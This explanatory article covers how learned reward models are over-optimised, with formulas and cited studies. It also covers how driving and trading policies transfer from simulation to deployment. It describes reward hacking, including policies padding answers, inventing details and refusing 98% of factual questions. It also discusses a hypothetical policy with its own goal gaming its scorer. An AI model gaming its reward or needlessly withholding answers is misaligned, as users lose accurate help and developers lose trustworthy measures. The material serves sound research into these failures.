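# Over-optimisation of learned reward models and the transfer of policies from training to deployment

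## Reward models, proxies and changes of environment

Over-optimisation occurs when training a machine-learning system past some point keeps raising its score but gives its designers less of what they wanted. Researchers have studied it closely in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which developers train against a learned estimate of human approval. It can also happen to a car that learns to drive on points awarded in a simulator, or to a trading program that a fund picks for its results on past prices. The car and the trading program are also used in conditions different from those in which they were scored, and behaviour that served the designers well under the original conditions may serve them badly under the new ones.

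### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each situation, and today it is usually a neural network. The environment is everything the policy acts on. Its dynamics are the probabilities that a given action in a given situation leads to each possible next situation. The reward is a number given after each action.

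*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates these terms with a thermostat. The situation is the room's temperature, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The dynamics are the physics of the room. At first the policy switches the heater at random and the temperature swings. Over many rounds, the training algorithm makes the actions that led to more reward more likely, until the policy heats the room when it is cold and stops when it is warm.

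Written out, the algorithm searches for the policy π with the highest expected return:

J(π) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The expectation averages over the situations that the dynamics produce. A mistake in either the rewards or the dynamics can therefore change which policy is best. The usual set-up for a language model is simpler, because the prompt is the situation, the whole reply is a single action, and the reply does not affect the next prompt.

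### Proxy rewards and true rewards

A proxy reward is a score that designers use to train or select a policy. The true reward measures what they actually want, and often nobody can observe it. For example, a thermostat's reward is a proxy if it measures the warmth of the room but omits the fuel bill, because the household cares about both.

In 2022 Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when the difference between a proxy reward and the true reward does harm. In their toy example, an owner wants a robot to clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen and cares about each equally, so the true reward is one point per room. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, but the true rewards are 1 and 2. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of rewards hackable if the proxy and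 the true reward rank some two policies in opposite orders. Regret is the true reward lost by using a given policy instead of the best one. A robot that cleans only the attic earns 1 out of a possible 3, so its regret is 2.

A proxy can leave something out without causing trouble. If it counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, it never reverses the true reward's ranking of two cleaning plans, as long as each plan is a fixed list of rooms. Reversals become possible when the robot can randomise. Suppose one robot always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, while another always cleans only the attic. The first earns the owner 1.5 points on average and the second earns 1, but the proxy gives the first 0.5 and the second 1. Skalse and colleagues proved that, in general, a proxy avoids such reversals over all randomised policies only if it ranks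 policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. This broader pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task, by the same measure. An over-optimised policy has become better at earning the proxy reward, but the proxy is an imperfect measure of the true reward. In experiments that use a stronger model's score (the gold reward) in place of the true reward, the gold reward first rises and then falls as the proxy reward increases.

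### Turning comparisons into a reward model

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect many such choices and train a reward model to predict them. The reward model is typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects scores to choices:

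P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

where r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a real comparison from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements of chatbot answers. When asked who the South African president was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions can change and that the reader should check recent sources. The annotator preferred the second answer. If a half-trained reward model scores the Zuma answer 0.4 and the Ramaphosa answer 1.6, the difference is 1.2 and the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.2)), or about 0.77. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 0.26. If the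 scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.23 and the loss 1.46. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss over all the comparisons. If a hundred people judged this pair and 77 chose the Ramaphosa answer, a difference of 1.2 would already fit their choices best.

The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 100.4 and 101.6 would give the same results. A score therefore has no natural zero, and a high one does not establish that an answer is good in any absolute sense. The comparison also does not record why one answer was preferred. The preferred answer was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious, and a reward model that simply added points for length would fit this pair just as well.

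### KL divergence: how far a policy has moved

Once developers have a reward model, they train the language model to earn high scores from it. Liu and colleagues warn that the policy may drift far from the model it started as and exploit the reward model's weaknesses. To limit this, developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting, so that the algorithm maximises the score minus β times the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, where β sets the strength of the penalty. According to Lambert, most implementations still used this penalty in 2026.

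For a trained policy P and a starting policy Q, the KL divergence is the sum, over all possible outputs x, of P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)). Its unit, when the logarithm is the natural one, is the nat. Suppose that on some prompt the starting policy gives a long answer half the time and a short answer half the time, and that after training it gives the long one 90% of the time. Then

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats.

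If the policy had not changed, the KL divergence would be zero. If the starting policy had given the long answer only 1% of the time, the divergence for the same final policy would be 3.8 nats, because the measure grows fast when a policy often does something it used to do very rarely. People in the field loosely call this measure "KL distance", but a true distance would be the same in both directions, and swapping P and Q in the original example changes the result from 0.37 to 0.51.

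In the same example, suppose the reward model scores the long answer 1.2 above the short one and β is 1. Going from 50% to 90% long answers raises the average score by 0.48 but adds a penalty of 0.37, for a net gain of 0.11. Stopping at 77% raises the average score by 0.32 and adds a penalty of 0.15, for a net gain of 0.17, the largest possible. Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the long answer.

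KL divergence is a rough measure of how much a policy has been optimised. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) warns against using it to compare different optimisation methods. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without changing its reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal and add little divergence.

### A driving policy and a trading policy

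Reinforcement learning needs millions of interactions with an environment, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), and letting a car learn from real collisions would be too dangerous. Developers therefore train driving policies largely in simulation. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a commercial system in which the driving policy receives rewards and penalties in a simulator, with the help of a second model, the Critic, that evaluates the driving. The Critic checks for unsafe driving, traffic violations, rough turns and uncomfortable braking, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

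The 2026 paper *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning* defines a more explicit reward. The car earns points for progress along its route, and multiplicative penalties reduce them when it strays from its line, points the wrong way, misses its target speed or moves jerkily. If the car collides or leaves the road, the episode ends with a fixed negative reward.

A score like this for safety and progress is the driving policy's proxy reward. The true reward covers much more. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress, collisions, legality, travel time, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and the effects on pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars. At deployment, the tyres, sensors and other road users are real rather than simulated, and the streets may differ from those the simulator's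 builders had in mind.

In trading, the usual proxy reward is the result of a backtest, a simulation of a strategy on past prices. Investors often summarise that result as a Sharpe ratio, which is the strategy's average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of its returns. A strategy that beats the risk-free rate by 8% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 16%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

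Abbade and Costa (2026), in *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, trained policies on daily prices of the NASDAQ 100 stocks. Their data run from January 2010 to January 2026, and they held out the 2025 prices for the final evaluation. In their main environment, the policy receives its cash, its holdings, recent returns and some technical indicators each day, and outputs a number between −1 and 1 for each stock that sets how much to sell or buy. The reward is the day's contribution to a running Sharpe ratio, minus a penalty whenever the portfolio falls further below its earlier peak. A fund could instead write a thousand trading rules by hand, backtest them all and keep the one with the highest Sharpe ratio. The Sharpe ratio on past prices is the proxy reward in that case too, because the fund is still searching for whatever scores highest on it.

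An investor wants a strategy that will make money in the future. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) sets the standard as a return that stays positive after costs and an adjustment for risk, in markets and periods the strategy's designers did not choose, and with a stated amount of capital. At deployment, the policy faces new prices and real fees, and its own orders can move the market.

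### Three gaps

Any one of three problems alone can make a policy that did well in training do badly afterwards. The reward may not match what the designers intended, the simulator may not match the real world, or the world may have changed since training.

If a driving reward has no term for how closely the car passes cyclists, the policy will pass very close to them to save a second or two. Even with a perfect simulator and roads that never change, it will do this both in simulation and on the road, and score highly in both. The simulator's realism does not prevent this, because the fault is in the reward. As Knox and colleagues put it, a perfect optimiser is only as good as the metric it optimises. A fund that wants steady income but rewards total return makes the same mistake, and may get a policy that takes large risks even if its backtest is accurate in every detail.

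A policy can also perform poorly in deployment because the simulator was inaccurate, even when the reward is correct. In *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026), for example, a car trained in simulation to reach a goal position overshot it in reality because the simulator modelled drifting inaccurately. After 20 trials of further training, the policy reached the goal faster and more precisely.

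Backtests have a cruder version of this flaw because the recorded market does not respond to the policy's orders. In the trading environment of *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance* (2025), the next state follows with probability 1 whatever the policy does. Waymo compares replayed traffic to stepping into a video in which the other cars move but do not react to yours. Scoring a policy's proposed actions against such a recording is called open-loop evaluation. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy's actions affect what happens next, either in a simulator that responds or in the real world.

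Some developers try to measure how faithful their simulators are. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that Waabi, a self-driving company, gives its simulator a "realism score" of 99.7%, based on its own paired tests of whether a car drives the same way in simulation and on the road. Even a perfect score would show only that the car's driving matches in the two settings, so a car that passes too close to cyclists in both could still score 100%.

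A simulator that matches the world when training ends can become inaccurate as the world changes. Zhu and Cai list a new market mechanism, a changed fee tier and a delisted asset among the shifts a trading policy may face. Signals that once predicted returns can also fade as other investors start to use them. Even a flawless backtest on prices from 2010 to 2024 only measures performance in those years. For the car, the change might be a new tram line or a law that allows electric scooters on the road.

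The proxy reward gives a first clue to which gap is causing the problem. If the reward doesn't capture the intention, the score can stay high after deployment even as users complain. If the simulator was inaccurate, the score tends to fall from the first day, and if the world has changed since training, it tends to fall later. This clue can mislead, because a policy may remain competent in a new environment while pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

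Distribution shift is the general term for a difference between the situations or outputs seen in training and those met later. It can come from a change of place or time, but a language model can also cause it during training, even on the same prompts, by starting to write answers unlike any that the annotators compared.

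## How true quality falls while the reward model's score rises

### Selection on noise

In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to one prompt, say 100, and a reward model picks the answer with the highest score. This does not change the language model, but it is still a form of optimisation because a larger n produces a higher winning score.

Suppose also that the reward model's scores are right on average but imprecise, so that each score U is the answer's true reward V plus an error Z that is independent of V. The highest-scoring answer is probably good, but its score is probably too high, because a positive error raises a score just as real quality does. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item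 is worth.

How much of a high score is real depends on how much V and Z vary. Take both to be normally distributed with mean zero, and look for the number k that makes V − kU uncorrelated with U. The covariance of V and U is Var(V), because Z is independent of V, and the variance of U is Var(V) + Var(Z). So

k = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(Z))

When variables are jointly normal and uncorrelated, they are also independent. Learning that an answer scored u therefore tells us nothing about V − kU, which still averages zero, and the expected true reward of that answer is ku:

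E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(Z))

If the means are not zero, the same formula applies to distances from the mean. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* proves the result and shows that it holds approximately for errors with any distribution, as long as they stay within a narrow range.

If V and Z both have a standard deviation of 1, on average half of any high score is true reward. The best of 100 answers has an average score of 3.55 and an average true reward of 1.77. Picking by true reward would give 2.51, so the noise removes about 30% of the possible gain. With 10,000 answers, the winning score averages 5.45 and the true reward 2.72. The gap between score and true reward has grown from 1.77 to 2.72, but the true reward has also risen. With normal noise, the average true reward always rises with the score, because k is positive whenever V varies at all. A growing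 gap therefore doesn't show that quality is falling.

Other kinds of noise can reverse the gain. Suppose a reward model is perfectly accurate except that it overrates one random answer in a thousand by 20 points. The highest-scoring of 100 answers has an average true reward of about 2.3, because most batches of that size contain no overrated answer. A batch of 1,000 contains at least one 63% of the time. An overrated answer is then chosen however bad it is, so the average true reward drops to about 1.4.

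Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out what happens to the true reward of answers scoring above a threshold as that threshold rises without limit. If the error is independent of the true reward and its extreme values die off faster than exponentially, the expected true reward of those answers keeps growing, provided that true reward has no upper bound. If the error is instead heavy-tailed, so that extreme values are uncommon but not vanishingly rare, and the true reward has much thinner tails, the expected true reward falls back to that of an unselected answer, because very high scores nearly always come from very large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also prove that whether over-optimising a measure is useless or harmful depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and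 the true goal.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and in most tests the scores looked roughly normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors. But they doubt that the errors of real reward models are independent of quality. If a reward model consistently overrates long answers, for example, a policy can learn to produce them.

### Four kinds of failure, with answer length as the example

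Scott Garrabrant's 2017 post *Goodhart Taxonomy* distinguished four mechanisms by which a measure stops tracking a goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) added subtypes and simple models of the mechanisms. Garrabrant considers the regressional kind, which is selection on noise, the hardest to avoid but by far the most benign, since someone who faces only this kind should still pick the option with the highest score.

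Answer length can lead to all four kinds of failure. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that annotators' preferred answers are longer than average, so a reward model can learn from this correlation to treat length as a sign of quality. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), the scores of a standard Bradley–Terry reward model had a correlation of 0.53 with length. If part of a long answer's high score is due to chance, the highest-scoring answer will be somewhat worse than its score indicates, which is the regressional failure.

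Extremal failure occurs when optimisation pushes answers outside the range where the measure worked. Suppose quality rises by one point for every hundred words up to 400 words, then falls by one point for every hundred words after that. If the annotators saw only answers of up to 400 words, a reward model that adds a point per hundred words fits their choices perfectly. It gives an 800-word answer a score of 8, although the answer's true quality is 0. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation, and notes that extremal failure is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions of extremal failure. In one, the reward model has fitted a straight line to a relationship that was always slightly curved. In the other, the relationship itself changes past some point, for instance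 because readers give up. More data from the familiar range might reveal the curve, but not a change that happens entirely outside that range.

In the causal version, length does not itself make an answer better. Informative answers are good, and they are also long because they contain more information. A policy that pads its answers makes them longer without adding information, so the correlation that the reward model learned disappears. Garrabrant's test for this failure is whether it goes away when one only selects among existing cases without changing them. The longest of ten ordinary answers will still tend to be informative, but an answer from a policy that has learned to write at length may not be.

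Adversarial failure occurs when someone with a different goal exploits the measure. If a company paid freelance writers by the reward model's score, writers who noticed that it favoured longer text would pad their work on purpose. A policy could do the same if it understood how its developers scored it and had a goal of its own. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged its models too weak for such strategies and warned that its formulas might not hold for stronger ones.

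These failures often occur together, and a real case may be hard to classify. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning against a reward model doubled the average length of an 8-billion-parameter model's answers on one benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A modified reward gave comparable or better quality at 1,178 tokens, so the extra length was unnecessary. That result alone doesn't establish whether the reward model had extrapolated too far or had rewarded a by-product of quality as if it were a cause.

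### Measuring the rise and fall

Tracking the decline in true quality would take a great many human judgements, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced the annotators with a gold reward model. This model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

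One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. With n = 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. With n = 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, which scored 0.95 and 0.55. Scores for a single prompt vary erratically, and smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts. The gold model also has faults, since it rated the pothole answer above the sponge.

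Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, and let R be the gain in average gold reward. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted their averages:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Each method has its own α and β, which must be estimated from data. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly that improvement is later undone. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

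For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of samples. With invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain is d − 0.2d², which gives the following values.

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
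| about 200 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = α/2β = 2.5, where it is α²/4β = 1.25. It falls to zero at d = 5, and any further optimisation leaves the policy worse than it was at the start. Reaching d = 5 with best-of-n would take about 200 billion answers to one prompt, which nobody will sample, so with these coefficients the practical danger is wasted computation and a slight loss of quality. Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further. Its gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and reaches zero at e times that value. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, which are also invented values, the gain peaks at d = 2.7 and reaches zero at d = 7.4.

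Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. When they then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, the formula predicted the gold reward well. This result matters more than the original fit, because it is easy to fit a curve to data one already has. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

According to the noise formula, if independent normal noise were the only problem, gold reward would rise whenever the proxy reward rose. It fell, so such noise can't be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall, and the β term, mostly to extremal failure, meaning that the policy's answers had drifted away from those on which the reward model was trained. They connect α with regressional failure, which makes the gold reward climb more slowly than the proxy. Extremal failure is one reason developers retrain reward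 models on fresh answers during optimisation. When a reader of an online summary doubted that the effects separate so neatly, Gao, posting as leogao, replied that independent noise of the right shape can be separated but that the rest is "a bit blurry".

Larger proxy reward models did better. With a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and 90,000 training comparisons, both coefficients for best-of-n changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. For reinforcement learning, α barely changed and β shrank as the proxy grew, so the decline started later and was less steep with larger proxies. The trends were regular enough to predict the peak gold reward for a proxy of a given size.

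More comparisons also helped, though the pattern was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than random guessing, which gives a test loss of 0.693. Repeating the same data helped little. Four passes through 2,000 comparisons gave an average test loss of 0.684, while a single pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one was no better at exploiting the reward model. It started from a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models are small by the standards of 2026.

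Gao and colleagues' most surprising result concerns the KL penalty, given how widely developers use it. At a given KL divergence, penalised policies earned more proxy reward but no more gold reward. The penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings, and leogao later reported that it did not appear in some other settings but recurred in other environments.

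leogao lists three gaps between a policy and what people want: the reward model is less reliable on unfamiliar answers, it captures its training data imperfectly, and the data may not reflect what people intended, for example because annotators chose answers that merely looked good. The third gap cannot appear in this experiment because the gold model is the standard, so its labels are correct by definition.

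*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) later found the same rise and fall in its best-of-n runs. In robotics, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that choosing among more candidate actions increasingly favoured those with inflated scores. But Khalaf and colleagues describe four possible patterns under best-of-n: the true reward may keep rising, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest harmless case, a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount, so the best answer still scores highest. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the answers that optimisation finds.

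### How much a set of comparisons can buy

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) relates the attainable gain to M, the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K, the KL divergence that the developer allows.

In their model there is a large stock of possible answers, and each has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes a random fraction p of the answers relevant. Someone picks M pairs of answers without knowing the rewards or the prompt, and learns which answer in each pair is better. The starting policy chooses among the relevant answers blindly. Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy that uses the comparisons and stays within K nats of the starting one can gain more than

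σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Up to constants, the gain scales as √min{log M, K}. The proof gives two separate upper bounds on the gain, and the lower one applies.

K limits the gain in reward because excellent answers are rare under the starting policy, so giving them often takes a large KL divergence. For normally distributed rewards, a general inequality about relative entropy shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive number t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, so the gain is at most σ√(2K). Gold reward also rises roughly in proportion to √K at the start of Gao's curves.

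M limits the gain in true quality because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about other answers, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. The comparisons can at most identify the best of the 2pM relevant answers. On average, the highest of that many normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), a bound that grows very slowly with M.

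Suppose that p is 0.01 and K is large enough not to matter. With 100,000 comparisons, 2pM is 2,000 and the ceiling is 3.90σ. With a million comparisons, the ceiling is 4.45σ, so ten times as much data raises it by 14%. To make use of the higher ceiling, the developer would also have to raise the KL budget from about 7.6 nats to 9.9. Raising the budget beyond that would not raise the ceiling further.

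Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a proxy that come within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling when K and the amount of relevant data are both large. They take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which gives a complete ranking of this small group.

They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and they split each prompt's answers into 300 pairs, giving 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these, adding all 300 comparisons for a prompt at once. They then ran best-of-n with many values of n on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached.

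For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. This is strong evidence that returns diminish steeply. The evidence for the square root is weaker, because a line in log M accounted for 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than the line in √log M. With noiseless labels, √log M fitted the two larger proxies significantly better. The gold scores were not quite normally distributed, so the pattern seems to hold even when the theory's assumptions are not fully met. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested it with human preferences or with policies trained by reinforcement learning.

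The theorem's ceiling never comes down, but Gao's curves can still fall because the theorem concerns the best possible use of the comparisons, and a real reward model may use them badly. In the proof, the ideal proxy scores each answer by its expected gold reward, given the data. Expected proxy reward and expected gold reward are therefore equal, so raising one always raises the other. The variance-ratio formula does the same on a small scale by shrinking a noisy score to the part that is likely to be real. A reward model trained in the usual way can give high scores to kinds of answer about which it has almost no evidence, and a policy that finds them will lose gold reward. The ceiling limits the peak of Gao's curve but does not prevent the fall afterwards. In the worked example, the peak gain of 1.25 at d = 2.5 is far below the 3.54σ that K alone would allow.

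### Flat averages

In some recent training runs, the proxy reward has climbed while the true reward hardly moved. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama policies against Qwen and Llama reward models, using the average of two larger reward models as the gold reward. After putting both rewards on a common scale, they calculated the share of the gain in proxy reward that had no matching gain in gold reward. If normal noise were the only problem, this share would stay constant during training. In one run it rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. Gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed level. Across the four pairings of policy and reward model, the final share was between 41% and 66%.

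Wang and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preventing a fall in the gold reward, which did decline slightly in an exploratory run with a weaker penalty. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty works like early stopping, which would halt a policy near its peak gold reward. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in most of their runs.

Length was associated with 14% to 30% of the excess proxy reward, so most of the excess had other sources. Neither of the proxy reward models could check facts. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident detail, and policies trained against it invented particulars in 97% to 100% of questions about studies, laws and towns that did not exist, compared with 83% to 95% before this training. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to displays of diligence, and policies trained against it stopped answering questions. The Llama policy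 left 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 21%, and typically explained how to look up the answer instead. Questions with false premises or no answer were rare among the training prompts, so a level average gold reward is weak evidence of how a policy handles them. In a sample of 228 pairs of answers with similar gold rewards but very different proxy rewards, the researchers found no text addressed to the grader, which would have been a sign of adversarial failure.

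In a legal-reasoning experiment, a flat average hid an even larger change. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions. Their proxy reward was a hand-written formula rather than a learned reward model. It added up the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the answer, and ignored correctness. During training, the smoothed proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward, which was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, stayed close to zero.

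Accuracy, however, fell from 50% to 7.2% on 320 test questions. The true reward did not reflect this drop because a model that guesses and a model that never answers both average about zero. Before training, the model gave a properly formatted answer 90% of the time, and 55.6% of those answers were correct, for an average true reward of 0.10. After training, it gave one only 10.9% of the time, and the average true reward was about 0.03. Of the answers it did give, 65.7% were correct, but there were only about 35 of them. On a smaller test set, the proportion correct among answers given fell to one in five.

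Many outputs may have lacked answers because they were cut off, rather than because the model had learned to avoid commitment. Sahoo and Shenk limited outputs to 256 tokens and told the model to put its answer last, but the proxy kept rewarding length beyond that limit. By the second half of training, outputs averaged 250 tokens. Under either explanation, the proxy rewarded the behaviour that removed the answers. Testing the same trained model with a higher limit would show which explanation is right. The experiment was a single run with one random seed.

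## Why an accurate reward model can still mislead, and what limits the damage

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held back from its training. The training and test comparisons typically both contain answers that the policy wrote before optimisation, so a reward model that predicts 99% of the held-back choices is accurate on the old policy's answers. Optimisation then makes high-scoring answers more common, including some that the reward model overrates but that were too rare in the test set for anyone to notice the error.

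### How optimisation reweights answers

Let π₀ be the starting policy, r(y) the score of answer y, and λ the strength of the KL penalty (β in the earlier example of long and short answers). The policy with the highest average score after the penalty is

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot help, so r(y) − λ ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives the formula. For the earlier example, it gives 77% long answers at λ = 1, as before, and 92% at λ = 0.5.

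Errors in the score go into the same exponent. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward into αq + (1 − α)s, where q is an answer's true acceptability and s is a feature that the preference data happened to reward. Each answer's starting probability is then multiplied by exp(αq/λ) and exp((1 − α)s/λ). As λ shrinks, the factor containing s can determine which answers become most likely.

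### A fault in one answer in a thousand

Suppose the starting policy writes good answers (true reward 1) and mediocre ones (true reward 0) equally often, and the reward model scores both correctly. One answer in a thousand quotes an invented source. Its true reward is −1, but the reward model gives it a score of 5. Only about two in every thousand test comparisons would include such an answer, so the reward model would look almost perfect. The formula gives these results as the developer weakens the penalty:

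| λ | KL divergence (nats) | Faulty answers | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no optimisation | 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.9% | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 7.4% | 1.05 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 84% | 4.34 | −0.70 |
| 0.25 | 6.9 | 99.99% | 5.00 | −1.00 |

The true reward peaks at about 0.63, near λ = 1.3, and then collapses. The reward model is the same throughout, but its average error on the policy's own answers rises from 0.006 to 5.0 by the time λ reaches 0.5.

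A policy that produces only faulty answers has a KL divergence of just ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which is less than the roughly 10 nats reached in Gao and colleagues' longest best-of-n runs.

### Small average error, large regret

Making the fault rarer does not remove the danger. If it affected one answer in a billion, the average error on the old policy's answers would be negligible, but a policy that wrote only faulty answers would still earn −1 instead of the possible 1, a regret of 2 as before. Such a policy would have a KL divergence of 20.7 nats from the old one, instead of 6.9. So unless a reward model is perfect, accuracy on the old policy's answers cannot by itself limit the regret of a new policy that can move any distance from the old one.

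A limit does exist for policies that stay close to the old one in a suitable sense. Define the chi-squared divergence as

χ² = (sum over all y of π(y)²/π₀(y)) − 1

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error under the new policy is at most √(mean squared error under the old policy) × √(1 + χ²). In the example, the mean squared error is 0.036, and χ² is about 705 at λ = 0.5. The limit is therefore 5.04, which is also the actual average error. When χ² is large, the test results are only weak evidence about the answers the policy now writes.

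Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, study the same problem in a reward model that has to learn which feature of its input matters. The inputs are normally distributed, the true reward depends on a single hidden direction, and the reward model is a two-layer neural network. Lowering λ moves the policy towards better outputs, but the exponential weighting also amplifies the network's errors. Higuchi and colleagues derive a range of λ that balances the two effects. The range shrinks when an imperfect proxy is used to weight the training examples. Their network is far simpler than a language model, so the result explains the trade-off but doesn't give a value of λ for a chatbot.

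### A geometric account

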